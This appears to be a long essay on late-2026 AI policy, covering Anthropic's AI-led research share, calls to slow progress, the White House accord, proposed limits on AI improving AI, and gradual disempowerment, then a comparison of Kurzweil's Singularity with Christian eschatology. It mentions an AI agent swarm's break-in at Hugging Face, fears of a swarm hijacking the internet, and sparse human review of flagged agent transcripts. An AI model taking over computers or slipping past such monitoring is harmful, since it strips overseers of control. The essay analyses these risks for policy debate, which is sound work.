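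Unsurprisingly, then, Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. The pace of progress is the more relevant measure for Altman's claim because it reflects results. But it takes time to establish that a recent change is sustained, and spending on chips has grown alongside the use of AI, which makes the causes hard to separate. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Both statements can be true if the speed-up was large but less than a doubling, or if it had only just begun.

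By the definition used so far, Altman's claim was premature. At the company that has published the figures, people still led about three-quarters of the work and supervised the rest. But the share led by machines had risen from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, which is also what one would expect shortly before machines took over.

One of Altman's own forecasts is some evidence against his claim that the Singularity has begun. In 2025 he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that "can figure out novel insights". Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November 2026. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Altman's forecast was loose, but it came true a year later, whereas the old ways of predicting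 are supposed to fail at Vinge's Singularity.

AI's recent discoveries have also created a new problem, because some of them bear on the codes that protect bank transfers and private messages. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in early December eight large technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to stronger codes. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The stronger codes exist only because cryptographers spent years preparing for quantum computers.

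### Calls to slow down

By September some of the people who build these systems wanted to slow down. Employees of the leading AI companies wrote an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives".

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the letter's phrase. He argued for a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He conceded that the break-in had hurt nobody and done little economic damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

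People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei still thinks one would have been pointless then. The models of the time could hardly act or deceive, and he compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

He proposed three steps:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
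- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Altman and Musk responded favourably. The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A company in the lead loses less from a general slowdown than its rivals do. This gives Amodei a motive for wanting one, but it doesn't make him wrong about the danger. A rule that governments enforced on every company would be less open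 to the suspicion of self-interest.

Ghaffary reports that President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that AI companies would set a safe pace by themselves.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it later called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). By late November it had released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

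### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI went to the White House and signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee reads the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

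The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". He praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and, the Associated Press reported, vowed never to "stifle" AI. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), although by most definitions superintelligence did not yet exist.

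Federal agencies still have some ways to put pressure on AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, opened an investigation into several of them, and its chairman warned against letting companies use safety as an excuse for rules that keep out competitors. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which must report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days.

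On 3 December the force agreed deadlines with the signatories. Each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and a minimum set of controls by 31 January 2027. The January deadline falls more than six months after the Hugging Face break-in. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in about the same length of time.

### The proposals of November

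On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would require only the leading developers to assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones.

The most original part of Amodei's proposal is a limit on how quickly AI can be used to build more AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later ones, except for safety work. The delay would bring people back into a process that might otherwise run without them. If each model took 30 days to design the next, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations in a year from about twelve to three.

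Anthropic adopted a weaker version for itself, with a 14-day wait. It also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that the company had raised $81.3 billion in a share sale eleven days earlier.

| Brake | What stops or waits | For how long | Who can enforce it |
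|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of its training | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until OpenAI was satisfied with its safeguards | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Nothing | – | The companies' own boards |
| Anthropic, November | Main training run of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 14 days | Anthropic |
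| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a much more capable model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | A government agency |

Only the last of these would bind a company that did not want to slow down, and it is not law. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, makes a law more likely, but Trump could veto it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a ban because he thinks authoritarian states would then build such systems first.

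A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because people might lose control of even a system that did exactly what they wanted. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and, in Altman's words, "as human capabilities grow". In 2025 he had hoped to scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

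OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. The measure is precise and hard to inflate, provided the model has not seen the test text before. But language models probably already predict text better than people do, so perplexity cannot easily show how far ahead of people a model is in other ways. It also describes one model at a time, and hundreds of agents carried out the break-in together.

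### Why governments and companies may need people less

Even if every safeguard works and every AI system does what its owner wants, the owners might still gain power over everyone else. Vinge raised a version of this worry in 1993. He thought that connecting people closely to computers was a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than building it from nothing, but that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Evolution had taught humans to treat competition as deadly, he argued, so a machine designed from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person.

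OpenAI's proposal does not deal with Vinge's elite. If the limit on AI rises with human capabilities, a few thousand people with computers in their brains could justify a limit that left everyone else far behind.

At present even a powerful elite needs the rest of the population, in at least three ways:

- **Money.** Taxes on individual incomes and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of the US federal government's revenue, so a government that ruined its workers would ruin itself.
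- **Force.** Rulers need soldiers and police who will obey. In Petrograd in 1917 soldiers who had orders to fire on crowds changed sides instead, and the tsar abdicated within days.
- **Work.** Employees can strike, as British mill workers did when they wanted shorter hours and higher pay.

AI could weaken all three. If machines did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from a few companies that own data centres. It could replace soldiers with armed drones, which would not change sides out of pity, and workers with software, which does not strike. Companies would also depend less on the public, because they could sell mainly to other companies, governments and the rich. Governments might still treat people well out of habit, law or kindness, but they would face much weaker consequences for treating them badly.

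Jan Kulveit and five co-authors built a general argument on this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems have also needed people to run them, so they have had to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. When AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people, that need disappears, and deliberate steering weakens because it partly depended on the need.

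Competition drives the process, because a company that leaves decisions to AI beats one that waits for its managers, and a state that does so beats its slower neighbours. Each therefore hands over a little more, even if nobody likes where this leads. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer depend on workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. None of this requires an AI to rebel. Altman's plan to spread superintelligence widely does not obviously help, because people who each had their own AI would still face pressure to defer to it. Mowshowitz raised this problem with Altman in 2025.

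Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments can also live without taxing their citizens much, though they still need human soldiers and officials. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed the same countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway stayed democratic after it struck oil in 1969, but it had strong institutions before the money arrived. If that order matters, people would do better to secure their rights before their labour loses its value than to bargain for them afterwards.

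Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is mostly about force. Today's dictators are limited because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to be as cruel as the orders require. He fears armies of autonomous drones, and surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, even if they have never said so. He also fears propaganda from AI companions that learn about a person over years, a far longer exposure than any persuasion experiment has tested. He thinks these tools "structurally tend to favor autocracies".

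Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party. Democracies come next, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that stop it turning its army on its own people. He also worries about AI companies, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one. A balance of power between countries would not solve the problem, since each government could still repress its own population. Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips, arm democracies with AI, and forbid democratic governments from using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He recognises that the first two measures would strengthen the governments that the third is meant to restrain.

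### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that use them, and the spread of those products through society. Methods may improve in months, but hospitals, courts and factories take decades to change, as factories did when they adopted the electric motor. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that institutions will have time to adapt, and that more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI.

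They also argue that an AI system, however intelligent, has only as much power as people give it, so societies can limit what it may do without first making it harmless. They prefer many modest defences to confining AI to a few closely guarded developers, which would create the concentration of power that people fear.

The Anthropic figures give them some support. Claude led a quarter of the work, but the pace did not double. AI probably spreads fastest at AI companies, since the people who build it also use it and no regulator has to approve each step. Hospitals will probably take much longer to adopt it.

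Other evidence from 2026 is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI has since beaten professional canvassers at raising money for charity, although the sums were tiny. Human checking also looks thin at Anthropic, the company with the best-documented system. About 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any one time. Monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those. Most flagged transcripts may be harmless, but people have to rely on the software's judgment for that.

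Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI spreads slowly, taking fifty years and still leaving people without influence. The dispute then depends on whether supervising AI will remain a job that only people can do or become one that machines do better. If machines do it better, people will keep the job only where laws reserve it for them, as laws reserve jury service for citizens.

Amodei doubts that institutions will keep up, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares politics to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Governments can move faster in a crisis, but Britain did so only after the London smog had killed thousands of people, and an accident with a far more capable swarm could be worse.

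### Whether AI could improve government

AI might also make governments better. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hopes that it could help courts apply the law more impartially and help people get services they are legally entitled to. In a modest step in this direction, one of Trump's orders in September set up an AI chatbot on America.gov, meant to guide people through services scattered across federal agencies. A future system could read every public comment on a proposed law, or explain to a tenant in plain words how to appeal an eviction.

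Such systems would make a government more capable, which helps citizens only if the government wants to serve them. Software that can analyze millions of conversations to find which services are failing could also identify who is complaining about the government. Courts and elections determine which way it is used, and they lose some of their power if officials no longer need the public for anything else.

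Amodei is hopeful that AI will improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to think that it will advance democracy and peace in the same way. Unlike diseases, political opponents can use AI against each other. He does suggest in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocracy might become as unworkable as feudalism did after industrialisation, because people would find an AI-powered dictatorship too terrible to accept. But they would have to refuse it before AI replaced the soldiers, officials and workers who could disobey.

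## Kurzweil's Singularity and the Christian heaven

Kelly told Gilman it seemed "kind of silly" that people talk about AI as if it will either bring heaven on earth or kill everyone. Newitz also thought that a future without problems looked like heaven. Other critics go further and hold the secular substitute thesis, that belief in the Singularity replaces the hope of heaven for people without religion.

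An eschatology is a doctrine about the last things, such as the end of the world, judgement and heaven. Most churches teach that Christ will return at a time nobody knows, that the dead will rise, and that God will judge everyone and renew the world. Many American evangelicals add a detailed timetable. A forecast could resemble these beliefs and still come true, so it makes sense to establish how close the resemblance is before deciding whether it matters.

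### Kurzweil's forecast beside Christian teaching

| | Christian teaching | Kurzweil's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Unknown, though some preachers have set one | About 2045 |
| Break in history | Christ returns | Machine intelligence far outstrips human intelligence |
| The body | God raises it, and it no longer decays | Technology repairs it, and later people change it at will |
| Death | God destroys it | Technology makes it a soluble problem |
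| The dead | All of them rise | Some may return as reconstructions |
| The universe | God makes a new heaven and a new earth | Intelligence spreads until the universe "wakes up" |

Because he sets a date for the Singularity, Kurzweil looks more like the evangelicals who predict when the end will come than like the churches. In the Gospel of Mark, Jesus says that nobody knows the day or the hour. Hal Lindsey and Carole Carlson still calculated in *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), which sold many millions of copies, that the end could come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948.

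Christian teaching and Kurzweil both predict a break in history, but in Christian teaching God ends the present world from outside it, while Kurzweil's Singularity is the next step in an evolutionary process that he traces back to the beginning of life.

Neither Kurzweil nor the churches quite promise an escape from the body, though critics often describe the Singularity as one. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil calls his body temporary and says that only its pattern lasts, but he thinks people will still need a body of some kind. Some details of the two visions are very similar. Lindsey and Carlson reassured readers with a weight problem that they would receive a glorious new body, and Kurzweil wants to redesign the digestive system so that people can eat whatever they like.

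Kurzweil thinks a main role of traditional religion is "deathist rationalization", persuading people that the tragedy of death is a good thing. This is only half fair to Christianity, because although Paul wrote that to die is gain, he also called death the last enemy that God would destroy, which is close to Kurzweil's opinion. The bigger difference is over who benefits. A Christian loses no part of heaven by dying early, whereas Kurzweil's plan requires people to stay alive until the technology arrives. He warned in 2005 that most baby boomers would miss it because they did not know how to slow their ageing. Kushner reported in *When Humans & Machines Merge* that Kurzweil, then 61, was taking 150 of his own pills a day.

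Kurzweil also intends to "resurrect the dead, including his own father", according to a New York Times report quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. His father, Fredric, was a musician who died in 1970. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his father's papers and has used his father's writings to make a chatbot that answers in his father's words.

A person's papers can record only a small part of their mind. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that written English carries about one bit per letter, so a page of 3,000 letters holds about 3,000 bits. Someone who wrote a page a day for forty years would leave about 44 million bits, which is under 5 per cent of the billion bits that Landauer thought an adult remembers. Photographs, recordings and other people's memories would add something. A superintelligence could fill the gaps with plausible guesses and might convince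 a son, but much of the result would be invention.

Kurzweil's own reasoning raises a further difficulty. He argues in the book that if someone copied him and destroyed the original, he would cease to exist, because the copy would be somebody else. He then becomes less sure, since the body constantly replaces its own matter, and ends by describing himself as a pattern that persists in time. On either view, there is only a weak case that a father rebuilt by a machine from letters would be the man who died. Christians have long debated a similar question, how God could raise the same person from scattered dust. The Catholic answer is that the soul survives death and later rejoins the body. Kurzweil's account includes nothing like a soul that would persist between his father's death in 1970 and the reconstruction.

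The last row of the table is the strangest. Kurzweil expects intelligence to fill the universe well before the end of the twenty-second century if there is a way around the speed of light, and after billions of years if there isn't. He would bet that there is a way, although no known physics provides one. In a dialogue in the book, Bill Gates asks whether Kurzweil's new religion has a God. "Not yet, but there will be," Kurzweil answers, meaning the universe once it is conscious. This reverses the Christian order, in which God comes first and makes the universe.

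### Where the comparison fails

Kurzweil's future contains no last judgement. In Matthew's Gospel, Christ separates the people who fed the hungry from those who did not. In Kurzweil's forecast, a person's fate depends on when they were born, how healthy they are and perhaps, at first, how much they can pay. Similar wording can hide this difference. The pastor Rick Warren tells readers of *The Purpose Driven Life* that each of them is a work in progress. Bostrom has used the same phrase to describe how human nature is seen by transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits with technology. Warren means that people should improve their character, while Bostrom is thinking largely of longer lives and greater abilities.

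The closest parallel to the last judgement came from LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a contributor imagined a future superintelligence that would punish everyone who knew it might exist but did not help to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post. The idea frightened some readers, but few people who work on AI take it seriously.

People would make the Singularity themselves, whereas Christians expect God to bring about the end. Some Christians give humans a part, such as the evangelical writer Rob Bell, who describes them as God's partners in renewing the world. But most churches teach that nobody can earn salvation, so they could hardly accept a heaven that engineers had built.

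Kurzweil will have been wrong if computers have not reached human-level intelligence by the end of 2029, or if nothing like the Singularity has happened by 2045. Lindsey and Carlson also risked being proved wrong by giving a date, but the central Christian hope has no deadline. Kurzweil's prediction of a conscious universe has no useful deadline either, because nobody now alive could expect to see it without the life extension he also predicts.

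The Singularity could also go badly for everyone. Christianity includes disasters such as hell, but believers are sure that God will win, and they think the final punishments fall on those who deserve them. In Vinge's bad cases, which include human extinction, people die regardless of how they lived. Kurzweil was more optimistic than Vinge, but he wrote in 2005 that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" and that nobody could yet devise a strategy certain to give future AI human values. He expected good uses of the technology to win, but did not claim that this was guaranteed.

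### The phrase "rapture of the nerds"

The doctrine of the rapture is based on Paul's letter to the Thessalonians, in which he wrote that believers alive at Christ's return would be caught up in the clouds to meet him. In the 1830s the Anglo-Irish preacher John Nelson Darby began to teach that this would happen before a period of terrible suffering on earth, which believers would escape. Most of the world's Christians belong to churches that do not teach Darby's version, but it became very popular in the United States, partly through Hal Lindsey and later through the *Left Behind* novels.

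The best-known early use of the joke is in MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, where it appears as "the Rapture for nerds" (Shalizi, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*). People who quote it against believers in the Singularity often forget that the nerds in the novel were right. They turned themselves into superhuman minds, and centuries later the people they left behind have to decide whether to destroy them. The novel therefore fits the threshold view much better than it fits the idea that the Singularity is a fantasy.

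Others besides MacLeod noticed the likeness. Red Herring (1999), a technology business magazine, reported that the Extropians, a group of mostly Californian enthusiasts for life extension and enhancement, jokingly called the changes they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture". Doctorow and Stross later combined two comic novellas into *The Rapture of the Nerds*, published in 2012. Doctorow says they "nicked" the title from MacLeod, according to *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004).

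By then critics were using the joke as an accusation. In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum opened a special issue on the Singularity with *Waiting for the Rapture*, which refers to "the rapture of the geeks" and argues that believers in the Singularity are too fixated on avoiding death. Kelly, who is religious, told Gilman in 2026 that there was "something to" the phrase.

### Whether the ideas come from Christianity

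A critic who calls the Singularity a religion may mean that its ideas descend from Christianity, that they have the same structure as Christian ideas, or that they meet the same needs in the people who believe them. Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

To show that one set of ideas descends from another, a historian has to find the books, teachers or institutions that passed the ideas on. David Noble tried to do this in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He traced Western enthusiasm for invention back to the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena began to treat the practical arts as a way to recover some of the perfection Adam had lost. Noble followed this hope through medieval monks to the seventeenth century and then to spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI.

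His case is strong for the early period. Francis Bacon, who did much to promote experimental science, wrote in 1620 that humanity had lost both its innocence and its power over nature in the Fall. He thought religion could partly restore the innocence, and the arts and sciences could partly restore the power. It is harder to connect Bacon to a computer scientist in the 1990s, who may have wanted to build intelligent machines for reasons unrelated to the Fall.

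Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Russian Orthodox librarian who died in 1903, held a belief close to Kurzweil's hope for his father. He taught that the living had a duty to use science to resurrect all their ancestors, and to settle other planets to make room for them. Fedorov's example shows that Christianity can lead someone to this idea, though nobody has shown that Kurzweil got it from him.

A closer link is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that evolution was leading all minds towards a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book. Huxley, an atheist, admired Teilhard's account of evolution but did not accept his theology.

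Oliver Krüger, a German scholar of religion, gives a more complicated account of the movement's origins in *Virtual Immortality* (2021), an English version of his 2004 book. He discusses Teilhard and Christian hopes of salvation, but also Enlightenment ideas of progress, the theory of evolution and the influence of computers and other media on how people think about their bodies. He borrows the philosopher Günther Anders's term "Promethean shame" for the inferiority people feel beside the machines they have made. That feeling has no obvious source in the Bible. Krüger avoids classifying the movement as a religion.

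Even the Enlightenment idea of progress may have Christian roots. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that it was Christian eschatology without God, still heading towards a final goal. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1966 that eschatology concerns an event that breaks into history from outside, whereas people who believe in progress expect something they have already seen happening to continue. Early modern scientists had seen knowledge accumulate and could expect it to keep accumulating without drawing on theology.

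Blumenberg's reply fits Kurzweil well, since Kurzweil starts from the falling price of computing. Good's argument that a machine could design a better machine does not depend on any Christian premise either. The hopes people attach to the Singularity are more likely to have Christian origins than the arguments that it will happen. But even the hope of living for ever extends well beyond Christianity, since Chinese emperors were taking elixirs of immortality centuries before missionaries reached China.

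### Whether they have the same structure

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known case for a shared structure in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He identified four features that ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world have in common with popular books on AI, mainly those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec:

- The world is split in two. In the ancient texts good fights evil, and in the modern ones intelligence and machines are set against ignorance and biology.
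- People feel alienated in the world as it is.
- A radically different world will soon replace it and end the split.
- Those who live there will need purified bodies, which in the modern books means robots or software.

Geraci relies mainly on a close reading of these books. He also spent time with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, and with users of the online world Second Life. He found that few of the researchers shared Moravec's vision, so the structure is more typical of a handful of popular writers than of the field.

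The parallels are real, but the features on this list are general enough to fit many other projects. A campaign to eradicate tuberculosis also divides people into the healthy and the sick, regards present conditions as intolerable, looks forward to a world without the disease and promises its patients healthier bodies. Nobody would call it apocalyptic, because it claims to change much less of life. A fair test would choose the features in advance, then check whether the Singularity matches the ancient texts noticeably better than other ambitious forecasts do. Geraci makes such a test harder by selecting the authors who write most about transcendence.

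One can find likenesses to other religions by the same method. In *The Singularity Is Near*, a character mentions Buddhist philosophies that deny any boundary between one self and another, and Kurzweil remarks that they seem to be talking about the Singularity. This resemblance is about as close as some of the resemblances to Christianity, and it would be odd to conclude that his forecast has the structure of both religions.

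Geraci claims more than a similar structure when he writes that Apocalyptic AI "directly borrows" its worldview from Judaism and Christianity. Similar structures can arise separately, as wings did in bats and birds, so his reading supports the similarity better than the borrowing.

### Whether they meet the same needs

The secular substitute thesis depends on what belief in the Singularity does for believers. In *Promise of Rapture for High Tech Elite* (2011), Kelly says the idea attracts people who are "scientific, rational, not religious" and gives them the comfort that heaven gives to others. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Kushner that it was a new religion, and "a particularly kooky one". Both men know the movement well, but they are giving their impressions.

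The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in the 2000s. Roughly two-thirds described themselves as atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, and about a quarter as religious or spiritual. Kelly's description therefore fits most members but not all, since those who already believe in a heaven do not need a replacement. The surveys cannot show that anyone took up transhumanism as a substitute for religion. A movement about technology will attract many scientists and programmers, who are less religious than average.

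Better evidence would come from following people over time to see whether those who lose their faith become more interested in the Singularity, and whether that interest makes them less afraid of death. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiments measured belief in science in general. Miguel Farias and colleagues reported in 2013 that rowers about to race expressed more belief in science than rowers at an ordinary training session, and that people who had just written about their own death expressed more of it than people who had written about dental pain. The samples were small. Researchers at 21 laboratories later failed to reproduce a well-known effect of reminding people about death, so this line of research now looks less reliable.

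People who expect a catastrophe are hard to reconcile with the thesis that belief in the Singularity is a substitute for religion. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, and colleagues there who think extinction this decade has at least a one in ten chance, are not getting much comfort from their belief. They might still feel that they live at the most important moment in history, as some early Christians did. But if both comfort and terror count as evidence for the thesis, it is hard to say what would count against it.

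### Horgan, Becker and Voegelin

The science writer John Horgan found the movement funny in 2008. He debated Kurzweil that year in front of several hundred enthusiasts at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, and told them he had once become a god-like cosmic computer on a drug trip and had not enjoyed it. In an article for IEEE Spectrum, he asked engineers to work on the world's problems instead of "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies".

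In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) says he is now frightened, because ChatGPT surprised him and some of the richest men in the world have taken up versions of the Singularity idea while growing close to Trump. He thinks believers are too clever to worship God and so worship technology, and that they want what the old robber barons wanted, plus longer lives and more territory.

His scientific case has weakened with time. He wrote that there had been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008, but cancer death rates have kept falling, and some patients who would once have died within months now live for years thanks to drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. In 2024 American regulators approved the first schizophrenia drug in decades that works in a new way. He is right that nobody knows how brains produce consciousness. This is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's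 heaven than to the Singularity, because an unconscious machine could still design a better one, but a person who hoped to survive by uploading their mind would gain nothing if the upload felt nothing.

Horgan relies heavily on the astrophysicist Adam Becker, whose book *More Everything Forever* (2025) examines whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonies are feasible or desirable. Becker calls the outlook behind these goals an ideology of technological salvation. He says it treats every problem as technical, promises endless growth that suits investors, and offers an escape from all limits. He shows audiences a clip in which Altman says that with a really powerful superintelligence, "addressing climate change will not be particularly difficult". Horgan objects that the data centres needed to build superintelligence are making the climate worse in the meantime.

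People who expect the Singularity may neglect present problems, as believers in heaven can, but this criticism does not depend on the likeness to religion and is stronger for that. Kurzweil himself endorses the philosopher Max More's worry that people who expect the Singularity to solve everything might stop trying to solve anything now. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, accepted that superintelligence and eternal life might be possible in a century but denied that this removed the need to deal with war, poverty and disease.

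The political philosopher Eric Voegelin made the most ambitious version of the charge, decades before anyone used the word Singularity in this sense. He argued in *The New Science of Politics* (1952) that modern movements such as Marxism and Nazism tried to "immanentize the eschaton", which means to achieve through political action, within ordinary history, what Christianity expects at the end of time. He traced this idea to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian abbot who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Spirit. Joachim's followers expected the last age to begin in 1260. Voegelin thought that Christian faith is hard to bear because it is uncertain, and that these movements offered certainty instead, along with leaders who claimed to know where history was going.

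Gilman applies this to the AI companies of 2026. He thinks a small group of initiates believes it is overseeing a technical process that will soon bring the last judgement, as either abundance or extinction. He also thinks this role flatters the company heads by making them prophets. An interviewee in *Promise of Rapture for High Tech Elite* made a related comparison with the Gnostics, ancient sects who believed secret knowledge would save them and looked down on ordinary Christians.

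The charge fits some of the evidence. Kurzweil calls the Singularity inevitable, and a few companies are making decisions that affect everyone, based on forecasts that most people have never examined. The charge fits Amodei less well. Gilman reports that Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, so he is not claiming to know how history will end. Voegelin also applied his diagnosis to the Puritans, liberals and believers in scientific progress, so it tells us less about any one of them.

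### How Kurzweil and Amodei answer

For twenty years, Kurzweil has had to answer the question of whether his idea of the Singularity is religious. In 2005 he quoted the writer George Gilder, who had described his views as a "substitute vision" for people who have lost their faith. Kurzweil found the remark understandable but said he began studying trends to work out when to launch his inventions. Asked at the 2008 Singularity Summit whether the idea had become a religious movement, he replied that it came from more than thirty years of research on technology trends, according to a short report, *Ray Kurzweil* (2008). In 2011 he called the comparison "incorrect", arguing that religions rest on faith and arose before science.

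These answers mainly address whether Kurzweil's idea comes from religion, and on that point they are believable. He concedes a good deal on whether it meets the same needs. In 2008 he said that the Singularity would achieve some of what religion had sought, "like a way to forestall death". His book also makes the comparison hard to avoid, since he writes that "we need a new religion", though one without a charismatic leader, and that freeing thought from biology is an essentially spiritual undertaking.

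Amodei shares some of the critics' unease. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he complains that people in AI, including the heads of companies, sometimes talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it dangerous to see practical goals "in essentially religious terms". In *The Adolescence of Technology* he warns against treating fears about AI the same way. He departs slightly from his own advice. The earlier essay takes its title from a poem about machines that watch over people with "loving grace", and its last lines describe the future he hopes for as a thing of transcendent beauty.

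### Believers who welcome the likeness

The comparison pleases some religious people. Cannon (2014), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, offers Kurzweil as evidence that religion is evolving rather than dying. He points out that Kurzweil was already a successful inventor but became famous as a thinker only after he started using religious language, as in the title *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The timing is consistent with Cannon's argument, although Kurzweil's fame also grew as computers became more important.

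Lincoln Cannon helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. Its members affirm that scientific knowledge is one of the means God has provided for people to achieve immortality and resurrection. This belief fits Mormon doctrine more easily than it fits most Christian doctrine. Joseph Smith, who founded the church, taught that God was once as humans are now, that humans can become like God, and that spirit is a fine kind of matter. Cannon therefore sees a heaven that people help build as compatible with God's plan, and possibly as the way God carries it out.

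A few people have gone further and tried to worship a machine. In 2017 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, set up a church called Way of the Future, dedicated to a godhead based on AI. It never attracted many followers. He closed it a few years later, then announced a revival in 2023.

### What the churches say

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, treats substituting an artefact for God as idolatry. It says AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which had mouths but could not speak. In its view, people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity and becoming slaves to their own work. It quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says that no man can form a god like himself. This contradicts Kurzweil's "Not yet, but there will be."

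The note also criticises transhumanists for treating the body as an obstacle, whereas the Church regards a person as an inseparable unity of body and soul. This criticism applies only partly to Kurzweil, who would rather improve the body than abandon it, but it does apply to the hope of living on as software. The Vatican therefore objects to the Singularity partly because it is unlike the Christian heaven, while critics such as Horgan object that the two are too similar.

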